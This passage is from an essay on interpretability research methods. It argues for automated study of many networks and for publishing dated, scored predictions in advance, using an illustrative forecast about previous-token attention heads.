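Trott expects progress to come from mapping how the design of models affects their mechanisms and behaviour. His summary of the work gives a reason for optimism. Larger models differed systematically from smaller ones, so it may be possible to find out why models differ. Making such a map would require examining far more networks than people can by hand, so automation seems more likely to help the search for general laws than to replace it. An agent that can describe one network in a day can describe a hundred that differ in a single training setting, and the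 results would show what that setting does.

### Predictions made in advance

A generalisation that fits every network examined so far may owe its success to adjustments that researchers made along the way. To rule this out, they could publish a prediction with a date before anyone examines the network it is about. For previous-token heads, it might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- *Population:* any transformer with ordinary attention and at least two layers that someone trains from random weights on natural text.
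- *Criterion:* on a fixed set of stories, at least one head gives more than half of its attention to the previous token, and removing all such heads at least halves the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences.
- *Existence:* a 97% probability that the model meets the criterion after pretraining.
- *Timing:* an 80% probability that the attention threshold is first crossed between 1 and 4 billion tokens.
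- *Position:* a 60% probability that the strongest such head is in the first half of the layers.
- *New objective:* a 70% probability that the model still meets the criterion after reinforcement learning.

The criterion includes removing the heads because an attention pattern alone is not enough to establish what a head does. Stating the population in advance is just as important, because otherwise someone could excuse a failed prediction by claiming afterwards that the model was outside the population.

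One can score such a prediction by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 97% scores 0.0009 if the event happens and 0.94 if it does not. A good score on the existence of previous-token heads would not be very impressive, because nearly everyone who knows the field would give a similar forecast. Scores on the predictions about position and reinforcement learning would be more informative, because informed people disagree about those.

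Predictions like this seem to be rare. The rotation experiments on bracket networks came close, because they set a target in advance for how well the effects of removing components should correlate between seeds. The results fell far short, which a target chosen afterwards could have hidden. OpenAI's post also forecasts that further transformative capabilities will come when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but this forecast concerns performance and does not specify which capabilities would count. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

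inneratom-ai has announced a study that will label neurons to check Cammarata's figure of 90%. The announcement doesn't include a predicted result or a rule for deciding whether a neuron has one main job, and the result will depend heavily on that rule. Anyone who believes the figure could still choose a model that nobody has audited, set the rule for counting jobs and publish the percentage they expect before the labels are available.
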